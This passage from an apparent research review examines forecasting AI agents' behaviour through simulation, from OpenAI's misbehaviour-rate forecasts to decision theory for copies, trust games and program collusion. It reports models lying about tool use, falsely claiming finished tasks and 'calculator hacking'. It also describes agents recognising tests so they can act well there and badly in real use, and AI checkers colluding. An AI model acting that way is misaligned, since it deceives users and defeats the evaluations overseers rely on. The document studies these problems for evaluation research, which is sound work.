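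Four categories show how mixed the results were. The rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low, the largest error for any category. This category accounts for almost nine-tenths of the amount by which simulation did worse than assuming no change.

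That assumption was hard to improve on because many rates barely changed between the two models. Simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Simulation is therefore most useful in categories where the new model behaves differently from the old one, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which those will be.

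The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved their software after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. Afterwards they found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. They also found an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates. Simulation still beat the corrected estimates (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

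### How much of the error came from the environment

A forecast can be wrong because the conversations have changed since the researchers collected them, or because the copy's software and tools differ from those in real use. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also having GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own later conversations:

forecast ÷ real rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes ÷ rate on GPT-5.4's prefixes) × (rate on GPT-5.4's prefixes ÷ real rate)

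The first ratio on the right is the prefix error. It uses the same model and software, so only the conversations differ. The second is the environment error, which compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of conversation. The two errors can cancel, so if old prefixes double a rate and faulty tools halve it, the forecast will be exactly right.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The prefixes can therefore account for at most a factor of 2.5 of the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, and the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. That is plausible because calculator hacking is the misuse of a tool.

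Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environment error arose because the software they used to generate the replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this, but the published forecasts don't show how much the fix helps. The result is still a warning for the seller, because OpenAI had the exact weights and real conversations, and an imperfect copy of the surrounding software still made one forecast wrong by a factor of 21.

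The prefix error may also have been larger than necessary because the researchers sampled conversations from a long period. They now think the most recent conversations would have been better. In the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the system prompt during those weeks.

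### Simulated tools in programming sessions

Agents depend on tools much more than chatbots do, so Williams and colleagues ran a separate test on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex. GPT-5.4 had powered the original sessions. The researchers had GPT-5.5 redo the last part of each one while another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

They gave the tool simulator up to four kinds of help:

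- the original session, so that it could return the recorded result when GPT-5.5 made the same call
- the code as it stood at the time, in a container where it could run commands
- a database of tool calls and replies from other sessions
- read-only access to network services.

A judge, also GPT-5.4, then received the start of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending in 11.6 per cent of cases when that ending was produced without the extra help, and in 49.5 per cent when it was produced with all four kinds, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

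Nearly everything on that list is private, so the two figures compare a tool simulator with and without private inputs. But they measure realism, and a realistic reply can still be false, like the balance in the replica bank. A single model judged the realism, and the researchers had tuned its instructions and the tool simulator's alternately over eight rounds. A stronger judge might notice differences that this one missed.

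A run in which GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions provides better evidence of accuracy. The rates of misbehaviour in that run were close to the real ones, or "just about, within error bars" in OpenAI's words.

For ordinary chat, the researchers also checked whether the simulation was recognisable as a test, which could have changed the model's behaviour. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9 to 100 per cent for standard evaluations. The researchers also measured how often the model reasoned privately about the people or systems overseeing it. It did so in 0.12 per cent of real conversations and in up to 76 per cent of runs in the standard evaluations. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate. Real prefixes therefore seem to remove most of the clues that a conversation is a test.

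### Private and public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new replies in 100,000 of these conversations and compared the misbehaviour rates with those in real use.

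Forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with the public WildChat data and 1.75 with recent private conversations. If the true rate were 100 in 100,000, an error of average size would mean a forecast of 244 or 41 with WildChat, and 175 or 57 with the private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50 per cent.

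This is the most direct measurement of how much private context improves a forecast, but privacy alone doesn't explain the difference. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, point out that the WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, two to three years before the use that OpenAI wanted to predict. About 67 per cent of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent contained only a greeting. A recent public collection of longer conversations might come closer to the private data.

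The average also understates the error for agent-related faults. Sheahan and Carroll ran five models on WildChat and looked separately at the six faults most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the other faults. That can't be a typical difference, because they also report an average error of only 3.6-fold across eight misalignment categories, six of which are the agent-related ones. A few extreme cases probably dominate the 37-fold figure. But a second measure, which allows for the noise in rare events, also showed significantly worse forecasts for the agent-related faults.

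Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because developers seldom let them see a model's private reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid this reasoning from the grader, the average WildChat prediction error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance.

In both versions of the experiment, the model read a complete, real conversation, so the comparison shows the value of drawing contexts from the right population. In the seller's formula, that is the value of a better estimate of P(*h* | *k*), the probability of each possible set of private inputs. The comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a simulator loses when part of a particular context is missing.

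### Why a good rate can be a poor prediction

All of these forecasts are of rates over many conversations. A seller who knew that exactly 50.9 per cent of buyers accept $90 would have a perfect forecast by OpenAI's measure, but would be right about a single buyer only 50.9 per cent of the time.

Conversely, accuracy is misleadingly high when a behaviour is rare. GPT-5.4 engaged in calculator hacking in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, so someone who always predicted that it wouldn't would be right 99.96 per cent of the time but miss every case.

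Errors in individual conversations can also cancel out. Suppose a copy misbehaves in 100 conversations where the real model behaves well, and behaves well in 100 others where the real model misbehaves. Their rates of misbehaviour are the same, though the copy was wrong 200 times. This doesn't matter to a developer that wants to know how often a fault will occur, but it does matter to a seller who needs to predict what one buyer will do. The developer also can't rely on the method for very rare events, since OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

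### Predicting an unfamiliar agent from its past games

*Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) studies individual choices by agents whose instructions the predictor couldn't see. The agents played bargaining and negotiation games. In bargaining, two agents take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, and in most versions delay reduces its value to them. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of one item, and each may have a private valuation of it. Every offer comes with a written message.

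The agents came from a student competition in December 2025. All 34 teams had to use Gemini 2.5 Flash or its lighter version, Flash-Lite, so their agents differed mainly in their prompts, control code and fallback rules. Counting revised versions separately, there were 91 agents, which made 11,341 decisions to accept or reject an offer.

For each decision, the predictor had the public facts of the game, the offers and messages so far, and up to 16 earlier games played by the same agent. Shapira and colleagues hid the agent's model, prompt and code, and any valuation that was private in that game. The seller is in a similar situation, but knows which model the buyer uses and can run it.

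The predictor is a statistical model for tables of data. It compares each decision with the agent's earlier games and with up to 3,000 decisions by 13 other agents, each built on a different language model. A small language model called the Observer also reads the game so far, and the predictor uses the Observer's hidden state rather than its guess.

The researchers scored the predictions with a measure called AUC. It is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of acceptance to a randomly chosen offer that the agent accepted than to one that it rejected. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. With 16 earlier games, removing one kind of information at a time gave these results:

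| Information given to the predictor | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.831 | 0.826 |
| No Observer | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| No label showing which games are this agent's | 0.779 | 0.817 |
| No structured game data, such as past offers and the round number | 0.778 | 0.615 |

The third row indicates how much the predictor learned about the particular agent. Without the label, it couldn't tell the agent's own games from everyone else's. Accuracy fell by 5.2 points in bargaining but only 0.9 in negotiation, where most of the predictive power came from the offers.

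In the purchasing example, the seller's AUC would be 0.50 with neither private input, 0.75 with the system prompt, and 0.95 with both the prompt and the memory. Comparing these figures with those for the games does not show that 16 past games are more useful than a system prompt. Offers in the games range from generous to poor, and much of a predictor's score comes from telling these apart. The seller has a single offer of $90, so it has to tell the buyers apart instead.

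Shapira and colleagues also asked a large model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, what the agent would do, given the current game and the agent's 16 earlier ones. Its AUC was 6.1 points below their best predictor's in bargaining and 6.7 points below in negotiation, even though Gemini was one of the two models the teams had used. This wasn't a simulation, because Gemini answered a question about the agent instead of playing in its place.

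The Observer improved predictions of the size of the agent's next offer only in bargaining, where it reduced the typical error on a $10,000 split from $552 to $473. In negotiation, the earlier offers already predicted the next one well.

### A few test scenarios

A few test scenarios can partly replace a record of a model's past dealings. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a 2026 conference poster by Cuhel, Za and Panos, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models in scenarios from game theory. Their method used a model's behaviour in 5 to 10 scenarios to predict its behaviour in others, with an average R² of 0.51 and a best result of 0.70.

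R² is the share of the variation in behaviour that the forecasts explain, where 0 is no better than always predicting the average. An R² of 0.51 leaves 49 per cent of the variation unexplained, and the typical error is about 70 per cent as large as it would be if every forecast were the average (√0.49 = 0.70).

These controlled experiments, in scenarios that the researchers had set up, show how well a model's choices in some situations predict its choices in others. They don't show whether the same approach would uncover a spending limit that a buyer had written into a prompt. Cuhel and colleagues found that identical instructions to be "rational" pushed different model families in opposite directions. Someone who obtained the buyer's prompt but ran it on the wrong model could therefore get even the direction of its effect wrong.

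### Models that predict themselves and each other

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse of the seller's problem by giving the predictor the whole prompt. They showed a model a prompt and asked it a question about the reply it would give, such as what the second character would be or whether the model would choose the option that brings in more money. The model had to answer without first writing out its reasoning.

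They trained each model on examples of its own behaviour, then trained a different model on the same examples and tested both on new kinds of task:

| Model whose reply was predicted | Accuracy when it predicted itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama were each better at predicting themselves than the other was, so the advantage can't come from one being generally more capable. Further training didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

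Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its reply internally and then report a property of it. As evidence, they trained GPT-4o further to change its behaviour, without asking it any questions about itself during that training. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time. But the models couldn't reliably predict features of longer replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

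The researchers obtained the correct answers by running the model on the prompt at temperature zero and reading its reply. Anyone with the weights and the full prompt could do the same and would be right about a short reply close to 100 per cent of the time, apart from small numerical differences between runs. When the model had to predict its reply from the same information, it was right about 49 per cent of the time. A seller that obtains the buyer's context would therefore predict the buyer's agent more accurately by running the copy on that context than by asking the copy what the agent would do.

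### What past behaviour can't settle

A larger record of past behaviour doesn't always lead to an accurate prediction. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how well an observer can infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, and how well those beliefs predict what it will do in situations where it hasn't been observed. The paper derives bounds on the agent's behaviour in those situations and presents them as a theoretical limit on prediction from behavioural data alone. The result assumes that a world model, an internal representation of how the world works, guides the agent's behaviour.

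The purchasing agent is a much simpler case, but it can illustrate why such limits exist. Suppose the agent follows a fixed spending limit, and the seller has seen it accept $75 and refuse $120. The limit could be anywhere from $75 to just under $120, so the record fits both an agent that would accept $90 and one that would refuse it. A hundred more acceptances at $75 wouldn't narrow that range. One acceptance at $95 would show that the agent would accept $90, but only for ordinary orders. If the system prompt has a separate rule for urgent parts and the agent has never bought one, the record contains no information about that rule.

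The seller can also test guessed prompts on its copy, but a prompt with an $80 limit and one with a $100 limit would both fit this record. To choose between them, the seller needs to see how the agent responds to a price between $80 and $100, or needs the prompt itself.

It is also uncertain how well the assumption fits agents built on language models. For example, beliefs about the world can hardly explain why Gemini was more generous with "BTC" than with "Bitcoin" in the dictator game. If a world model doesn't guide an agent's choices, the bounds don't apply to that agent, and its past behaviour could be an even poorer guide to what it will do next.

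### The comparison that is missing

The methods differ most in what the predictor knows:

| Method | What the predictor has | What it lacks | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation on private conversations (Williams and colleagues) | The model and recent real contexts | An exact copy of the environment; future conversations | Rates of misbehaviour | Average error 1.75-fold |
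| Simulation on public conversations (Williams and colleagues) | The model and older public contexts | Recent private contexts | Rates of misbehaviour | Average error 2.44-fold |
| Past games (Shapira and colleagues) | Public offers and messages; 16 earlier games | The agent's model, prompt, code and private values | One decision to accept or reject | AUC of about 0.83 |
| Test scenarios (Cuhel and colleagues) | Choices in 5–10 scenarios | Choices in the remaining scenarios | Behaviour in those scenarios | Average R² of 0.51 |
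| Self-prediction (Binder and colleagues) | The full prompt and the model's own weights | A run of the model on the prompt | A property of one reply | About 49% correct |
| Prediction by another model (Binder and colleagues) | The full prompt and examples of past behaviour | The weights of the model in question | A property of one reply | 32–37% correct |

The results can't be ranked because each method has its own task and measure. Only the first two rows differ mainly in the contexts available, and both concern rates. None of these works predicts the same agents' decisions twice, once by running a copy with the real private inputs and once by running a copy without them. The experiments on system prompts and retrieved documents come close, since they change one input and record how the agent's behaviour shifts. But they don't include a simulator that must guess the missing input, so they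 don't measure how much accuracy a simulator would lose without that input.

The student competition would be a good place to start. Shapira and colleagues have the complete code for 23 of the final-round entries. For each decision in those agents' games, a researcher could compare three predictions:

1. Run the agent with its own prompt, code and private valuation.
2. Run the same Gemini model many times with prompts the researcher has guessed, and average the results.
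3. Use only the agent's earlier games, as Shapira and colleagues did.

The gap between the first two would show how much accuracy is lost without the private inputs. The gap between the last two would show whether having the weights helps a seller that can't see the buyer's prompt, or whether the seller would do better to study the buyer's past deals.

The test would probably understate how much accuracy is lost when predicting a real purchasing agent without its private inputs. The games are short, and an agent playing them needs little beyond its instructions, its private valuation and the conversation so far. A company's agent might also consult years of notes, internal policies and live prices. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a closed model, so the experiment would work only while Google still offers the version the students used.

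## What incomplete context does to Newcomb-like situations

A seller can get much of an agent's context wrong and still leave the agent facing Newcomb's problem. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, observed that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree even when the predictor is quite unreliable. The predictor could be a replica of the chooser, such as a pattern of bits in a computer, and even a poor replica may have some predictive power. How often the replica needs the right context depends on the size of the prizes.

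### The threshold for one-boxing

Suppose the predictor reproduces the agent's context with probability *c*. When it does, its copy chooses as the agent does and the prediction is right. When it doesn't, it predicts one-boxing with probability *q*, whatever the agent actually chooses. The opaque box holds the large prize *L* if the predictor expects one-boxing, and the transparent box always holds the small prize *s*. Evidential decision theory assigns these values:

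V(one box) = *L* × [*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*]

V(two boxes) = *s* + *L* × (1 − *c*)*q*

The terms with *q* cancel when one value is subtracted from the other:

V(one box) − V(two boxes) = *cL* − *s*

One-boxing is therefore better exactly when *c* > *s*/*L*. With the usual $1,000 and $1 million, the break-even chance of reproducing the context is 0.1 per cent. This agrees with the 50.05 per cent accuracy given earlier, because a predictor that guesses at random in the other 99.9 per cent of cases is right 50.05 per cent of the time overall.

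Ordinary business rarely offers prizes a thousand times apart. Suppose the seller has to pack one of two parts before the purchasing agent settles the bill. The better part is worth $40 more to the buyer. The agent can also claim a $20 credit for an earlier late delivery, whichever part is in the box, and it must decide before the box arrives. The seller packs the better part only if it predicts that the agent won't claim. Leaving the credit corresponds to one-boxing, and the threshold is 20/40, or 50 per cent. If *q* is one half, the expected gains are:

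| Chance that the seller reproduces the context | Agent leaves the credit | Agent claims the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20 | $40 |
| 25% | $25 | $35 |
| 50% | $30 | $30 |
| 75% | $35 | $25 |
| 100% | $40 | $20 |

Causal decision theory recommends claiming the credit in every row. The seller has already packed the box, so if the better part is inside with probability *p*, claiming the credit brings 20 + 40*p* dollars and not claiming it brings 40*p*. A higher *c* doesn't change that comparison.

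A causal reasoner might still leave the credit if it thinks it could be the seller's copy. A copy running on the exact context can't tell that it is a copy, and its choice causes the seller to pack one part or the other. For each real run on this context, there are on average *c* copies. If the agent counts every run equally and cares about what the real buyer receives, its chance of being the copy is *c*/(1 + *c*). Leaving the credit then gains 40 × *c*/(1 + *c*) and costs 20 × 1/(1 + *c*), which gives the same threshold of 50 per cent. But the argument fails if the agent has read a note that the seller couldn't have known about or guessed, because the agent then knows it isn't the seller's copy, and causal reasoning again favours claiming the credit.

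### What a run on the wrong context reveals

A prediction from the wrong context is probably still related to the agent's choice when the copy has the same weights, though the calculation assumed it was unrelated. An agent that sees itself leave the credit learns something about how its model handles such cases, and so about what a copy with a somewhat different prompt probably did.

Let *d* measure this link. Among cases where the seller has the wrong context, *d* is the chance that it predicts leaving if the agent leaves the credit, minus the chance that it predicts leaving if the agent claims. Evidential decision theory then recommends leaving the credit when

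*c* + (1 − *c*)*d* > *s*/*L*

If *c* is 30 per cent, the agent should claim the credit when *d* is zero but leave it when *d* is 0.4, because the left side is then 0.58.

The link can also be negative. Suppose the real prompt includes an instruction to be generous to suppliers, but the seller's guess includes one to economise strictly. An obedient model would leave the credit under the real prompt and claim it under the guessed one. Leaving the credit would then be evidence that the agent is obedient, and so that the copy claimed. With *c* at 55 per cent and *d* at −0.2, the left side is 0.46 and the agent should claim.

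**Functional decision theory**, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, treats a choice as the output of a function and evaluates each option by what would follow if the function returned it. A copy run on the agent's exact context computes the same function on the same input, so the theory treats its choice and the agent's as a single output. A copy run on a different context gets the same treatment only if the difference doesn't matter to the decision. If the seller guessed the wrong delivery address, the copy and the agent presumably still reason about the credit in the same way, but they don't if the seller missed an instruction to claim every credit.

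The theory excludes merely statistical links. Suppose training happened to give some models both a habit of claiming credits and a tendency to use a certain greeting, and the seller bases its prediction on the greeting. An evidential reasoner may count that link, but a functional one doesn't, because the greeting isn't a computation of the agent's decision. There is no agreed test for when two runs compute the same decision, and a language model makes the problem harder because any token in its context can affect the output.

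**Updateless decision theory**, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, evaluates a whole policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for every context the agent might read. It compares policies from the standpoint of an agent that hasn't yet read any of them. Leaving the credit in a particular context gains *L* each time the seller's copy runs on that context, and costs *s* each time the real agent reads it. The best policy therefore leaves the credit in context *h* when

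(how often the seller's copy reads *h*) / (how often the real agent reads *h*) > *s*/*L*

If the seller draws contexts at random from those of the buyers it actually meets, it almost never draws the individual buyer's own context, so *c* is close to zero. But each context appears in its runs as often as in reality, so the ratio is 1 and the updateless agent leaves the credit. An evidential reasoner that sees no link between contexts would claim it. The updateless recommendation gives weight to contexts that the agent already knows it isn't in. An owner who writes the policy in advance has good reason to want that, but an agent that has just read its own context may see only a $20 loss.

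Under the same rule, the ratio is zero when a context contains a private note that never appears in the seller's simulations. The agent's best policy is then to claim the credit whenever the note is present and to decline the credit in every context the seller might test. This gets the agent both the better part and the credit, worth $60 together. A seller that expects this has no reason to pack the better part based on its simulation.

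### The tickle defence

Defenders of evidential decision theory have an argument that removes many of these links. It comes from a different puzzle, in which a lesion causes both cancer and an urge to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking seems to be bad news, because smokers are more likely to have the lesion. The philosopher Ellery Eells and others replied in the early 1980s that a person can notice the urge (the "tickle") before deciding. The urge is already all the evidence about the lesion that their behaviour could provide, so smoking adds no bad news and evidential decision theory permits it.

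The purchasing agent can read its own context. Suppose the seller ran its copy on the public inputs alone. If the agent reads those inputs and knows how its model responds to them, it already knows the prediction, and its own choice gives it no further evidence about that prediction. The seller never saw the instruction that inclines the agent to claim, so following that instruction isn't evidence that the seller predicted a claim. In this case *d* is zero, and an evidential reasoner has no reason to leave the credit if the seller always uses the wrong context.

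The tickle defence is weaker against a seller with the exact context. The agent can't learn what the copy chose just by reading the context. It would also have to know what its weights will do with that context, and it hasn't yet finished that computation, which is the same one that produces the copy's choice. So the defence removes the term (1 − *c*)*d* but normally leaves *c* in place.

An agent that samples at random is an exception if it knows, for example, that its model leaves the credit in exactly 70 per cent of runs on this context. The copy made its own random draw, so the chance that it left the credit is 70 per cent whatever the agent does now. Evidential decision theory then recommends claiming the credit even if the seller has the whole context. Few agents could know such a figure without testing themselves. Even after training, Binder and colleagues' models were right only about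 half the time about properties of their own short replies.

### Copies with the same weights and different prompts

Lewis's title refers to a second puzzle, the prisoner's dilemma, in which the other player takes the place of the predictor. Two purchasing agents built on the same model might face it if each can either respect a shared limit on orders or exceed it. Suppose the payoffs are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
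|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Agent defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

An agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other agent 2, so the ratio of the small prize to the large one is again one half. Let *g* be the chance that the other agent cooperates if this one cooperates, minus the chance that the other agent cooperates if this one defects. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating when *g* is above 0.5.

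Even with identical prompts, *g* can be lower than that. Both copies cooperate with the same probability *p*, but each makes its own random draw. If the agent is unsure of *p*, its own choice is evidence about it, and

*g* = variance of *p* / [mean of *p* × (1 − mean of *p*)]

An agent that thinks *p* is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, has *g* = 1 and should cooperate. One that considers every value of *p* equally likely has *g* = (1/12)/(1/4) = 1/3 and should defect. An agent that knows *p* exactly has *g* = 0, which is the sampling case from the tickle defence.

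Different prompts usually weaken the link further. Suppose, using invented figures, that *g* is 0.9 for copies with the same prompt and 0.2 for copies with different ones. An agent that can't see the other's prompt should then cooperate when the chance *c* that the prompts match satisfies 0.9*c* + 0.2(1 − *c*) > 0.5, which means *c* must exceed about 43 per cent. In Rodríguez Salgado's experiment, one added sentence reversed the choices of four leading models. If only one of two copies had that sentence in its prompt, a copy that reasoned "the other has my weights, so it will do as I do" would nearly always be wrong.

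Training can also reduce cooperation between copies that share a prompt. In 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, an open model, on 32 one-round dilemmas, each against another instance with the same weights and prompt. For each prompt they sampled 16 answers, scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. In a large group where 90 per cent cooperate, a cooperator scores 0.8 and a defector 1.8. Defection always scores higher because the scoring holds the other answers fixed, as causal decision theory does.

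The training also changed the model's abstract opinions. When asked which decision theory is correct, the trained model named causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as before. On a test of 130 questions about attitudes, 24 answers changed from matching only evidential decision theory to matching only causal decision theory, and two changed the other way. The researchers think it very unlikely that developers would train a commercial model on dilemmas this direct, and they have no good estimate of the effect in more realistic training. But the result means that a shared prompt alone doesn't determine how copies will treat each other.

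### Simulation in a trust game

In Newcomb's problem the predictor always predicts, but a real simulator can decide whether simulating is worth the effort, and the other side can choose its agent with that in mind. Kovařík and colleagues study this in a game where Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. If she lends the money and the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If the robot defects, she loses the $100,000 and Bob gains it. If she declines, neither gains anything.

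Let *p* be the chance that the robot cooperates. Alice's expected gain from trusting it, in thousands of dollars, is 20*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 100/120, or 83.3 per cent. If Alice trusts the robot, Bob earns more when it defects, so without simulation she walks out.

**Learning the exact action.** Suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot and learn what it will do. If Bob always sent an honest robot, she would skip the fee and trust it blindly, which would tempt him to send a dishonest one. In equilibrium, both therefore randomize. With these payoffs, the robot defects 2 per cent of the time, while Alice simulates 80 per cent of the time and trusts blindly otherwise. On average, she gains $17,600 and Bob gains $20,000. Walking out is still an equilibrium, so simulation makes the better outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it.

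Lowering the simulation fee makes Bobble, the AI company, cheat less but doesn't change how often Alice simulates. Kovařík and colleagues set the fee at $7,000, at which Bobble cheats 7 per cent of the time and Alice simulates five times in six. If the fee fell to $1,000, Bobble would cheat 1 per cent of the time and Alice would simulate just as often, because she has to simulate just enough to offset Bobble's incentive to cheat, which the fee doesn't affect.

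All this assumes that Alice's simulation includes everything relevant. Suppose instead that she reproduces the robot's context with probability *c* in the $100,000 game, and that a copy without its hidden instructions always cooperates. Even if she simulates every time, a dishonest robot gets past her with probability 1 − *c* and earns Bob 100(1 − *c*). An honest one earns him 20. Bob has a reason to be honest only if

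100(1 − *c*) ≤ 20

so *c* must be at least 80 per cent. Below that, he does better with a defecting robot however often she simulates, and she should walk out. This is a much stricter requirement than the 0.1 per cent in Newcomb's problem, because a successful cheat earns Bob five times as much as honesty. Bob can also choose where to put the instruction. If he knows which inputs Alice can't see, *c* may be close to zero.

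*Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that even slight noise in observing the first player's move removes the advantage of moving first. The same could happen with Alice and Bob if wrong contexts sometimes made honest robots look dishonest. If Alice were sure of Bob's honesty, she would dismiss a bad result as an error, and Bob would have no reason to stay honest. In the calculation above, though, a wrong context can only make a robot look better than it is, so a bad result proves that the robot is dishonest, and trust can survive some missing context.

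A simulator with the whole context but no random seed learns how often the robot cooperates, not what it will do this time. In the trust game, that knowledge doesn't help. Bob can replace a robot that always cooperates with one that does so 99 per cent of the time, since Alice will still trust it after she simulates. By the same reasoning, he can lower the rate to just above 83.3 per cent. Alice's expected gain from trusting the robot is then almost zero, which doesn't cover the $2,000 she paid to simulate it. She therefore has no reason to simulate, and the only equilibrium is again for her to walk out. If Bob could prove that his robot doesn't randomise, simulating it without the seed would be as informative as simulating it with the seed, and he could regain her trust.

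Probability-only simulation does help if Alice can trust Bob partially. Kovařík and colleagues add an option in which each gains $10,000 if the robot cooperates, while she loses only $25,000, and Bob gains that amount, if it defects. Full trust is now better for her than partial trust only if

20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) > 10*p* − 25(1 − *p*)

which requires *p* to be above 75/85, or 88.2 per cent. If Bob's robot cooperates less often than this, a simulating Alice switches to partial trust, and his expected gain drops from about $29,400 to about $11,800. He therefore has a reason to stop at 88.2 per cent, where her expected gain from full trust is about $5,900, enough to cover the fee.

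In equilibrium, Bob sends this robot 92 per cent of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8 per cent. Alice simulates the robot in about 31 per cent of cases and otherwise gives it partial trust. On average, she gains about $3,400 and he gains about $17,200. The robot must not be able to tell which level of trust it has received. For an AI agent, this means the context must not reveal the level of trust, as an account balance in a tool result could.

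### How much one program must know about another

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) varies how much programs know about their opponents, between everything and nothing. Eight small programs play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, mutual defection gives 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator loses 1. Each program receives a probability for each of the eight programs it might be facing. It cooperates if the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with add up to at least a set threshold, which the researchers call caution.

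They measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Eight equally likely programs amount to three bits of uncertainty, so a transparency of 0.48 removes about 1.4 bits. One family of signals makes programs hard to tell apart if they behave alike, and the other if their source code is alike. At each level of caution, full cooperation became an equilibrium at a definite point:

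| Caution | Transparency needed, signals based on behaviour | Transparency needed, signals based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The researchers also simulated populations in which programs with higher scores become more common. At or above the threshold, every population ended in full cooperation. Below it, almost all ended in mutual defection. The exceptions, in three narrow ranges of low transparency with behavioural signals, cycled without settling, and mutual cooperation occurred about 20 per cent of the time.

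A second exception is that some outcomes depend on an unsolved mathematical question about how long certain proofs must be in the logic the programs use, and the table assumes one answer. Under the other answer, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at high levels of caution, cooperation also appears at some low levels of transparency, disappears as transparency rises, and then returns. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level under either answer. The programs are far simpler than language models, so the thresholds don't show how much of a real agent's context the other side must see. Duclaux and colleagues worry about cooperation because in their main application it represents collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other.

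They also prove a result that applies more directly to hidden prompts. If each player can always swap its program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, the pure equilibria (in which neither player randomises its choice of program) have exactly the same outcomes as in the original game without transparency. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Publishing an agent's weights while keeping its system prompt secret comes close to this case, since the owner can add an instruction to defect without changing anything the opponent sees.

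Testing an agent from outside has a similar gap. If the seller sees only the agent's behaviour on certain test offers, the owner can make it behave differently on all others. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests deter this only if the agent can't distinguish them from real use. An agent that recognises a simulation by its imitated tool replies could therefore behave well there and badly in the real deal.

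### When an agent gains by revealing its context

In the credit example, better prediction helps agents that leave the credit and hurts agents that claim it. As *c* rises from 0 to 100 per cent, the payoff for leaving the credit rises from $20 to $40, and the payoff for claiming it falls from $40 to $20. An owner would do best with an agent that leaves the credit and a seller that knows it will. The owner can arrange this by putting an instruction to leave the credit in the system prompt and showing the prompt to the seller before the seller packs the box, provided the seller can verify that the agent will use that prompt. Causal decision theory also recommends doing this, because it influences the prediction. The two theories disagree only about what the agent should do once the box is packed.

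An agent does better to hide information that the other side would use only against it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, simulation benefits only the simulator. They also describe a game in which simulation harms both sides, because the simulated player will cooperate only if it can keep something private. In such cases, an agent may do better to reveal its probabilities but keep its random seed secret. For this reason, some games in their later work have better outcomes when simulation reveals only the agent's probabilities than when it reveals the exact action.

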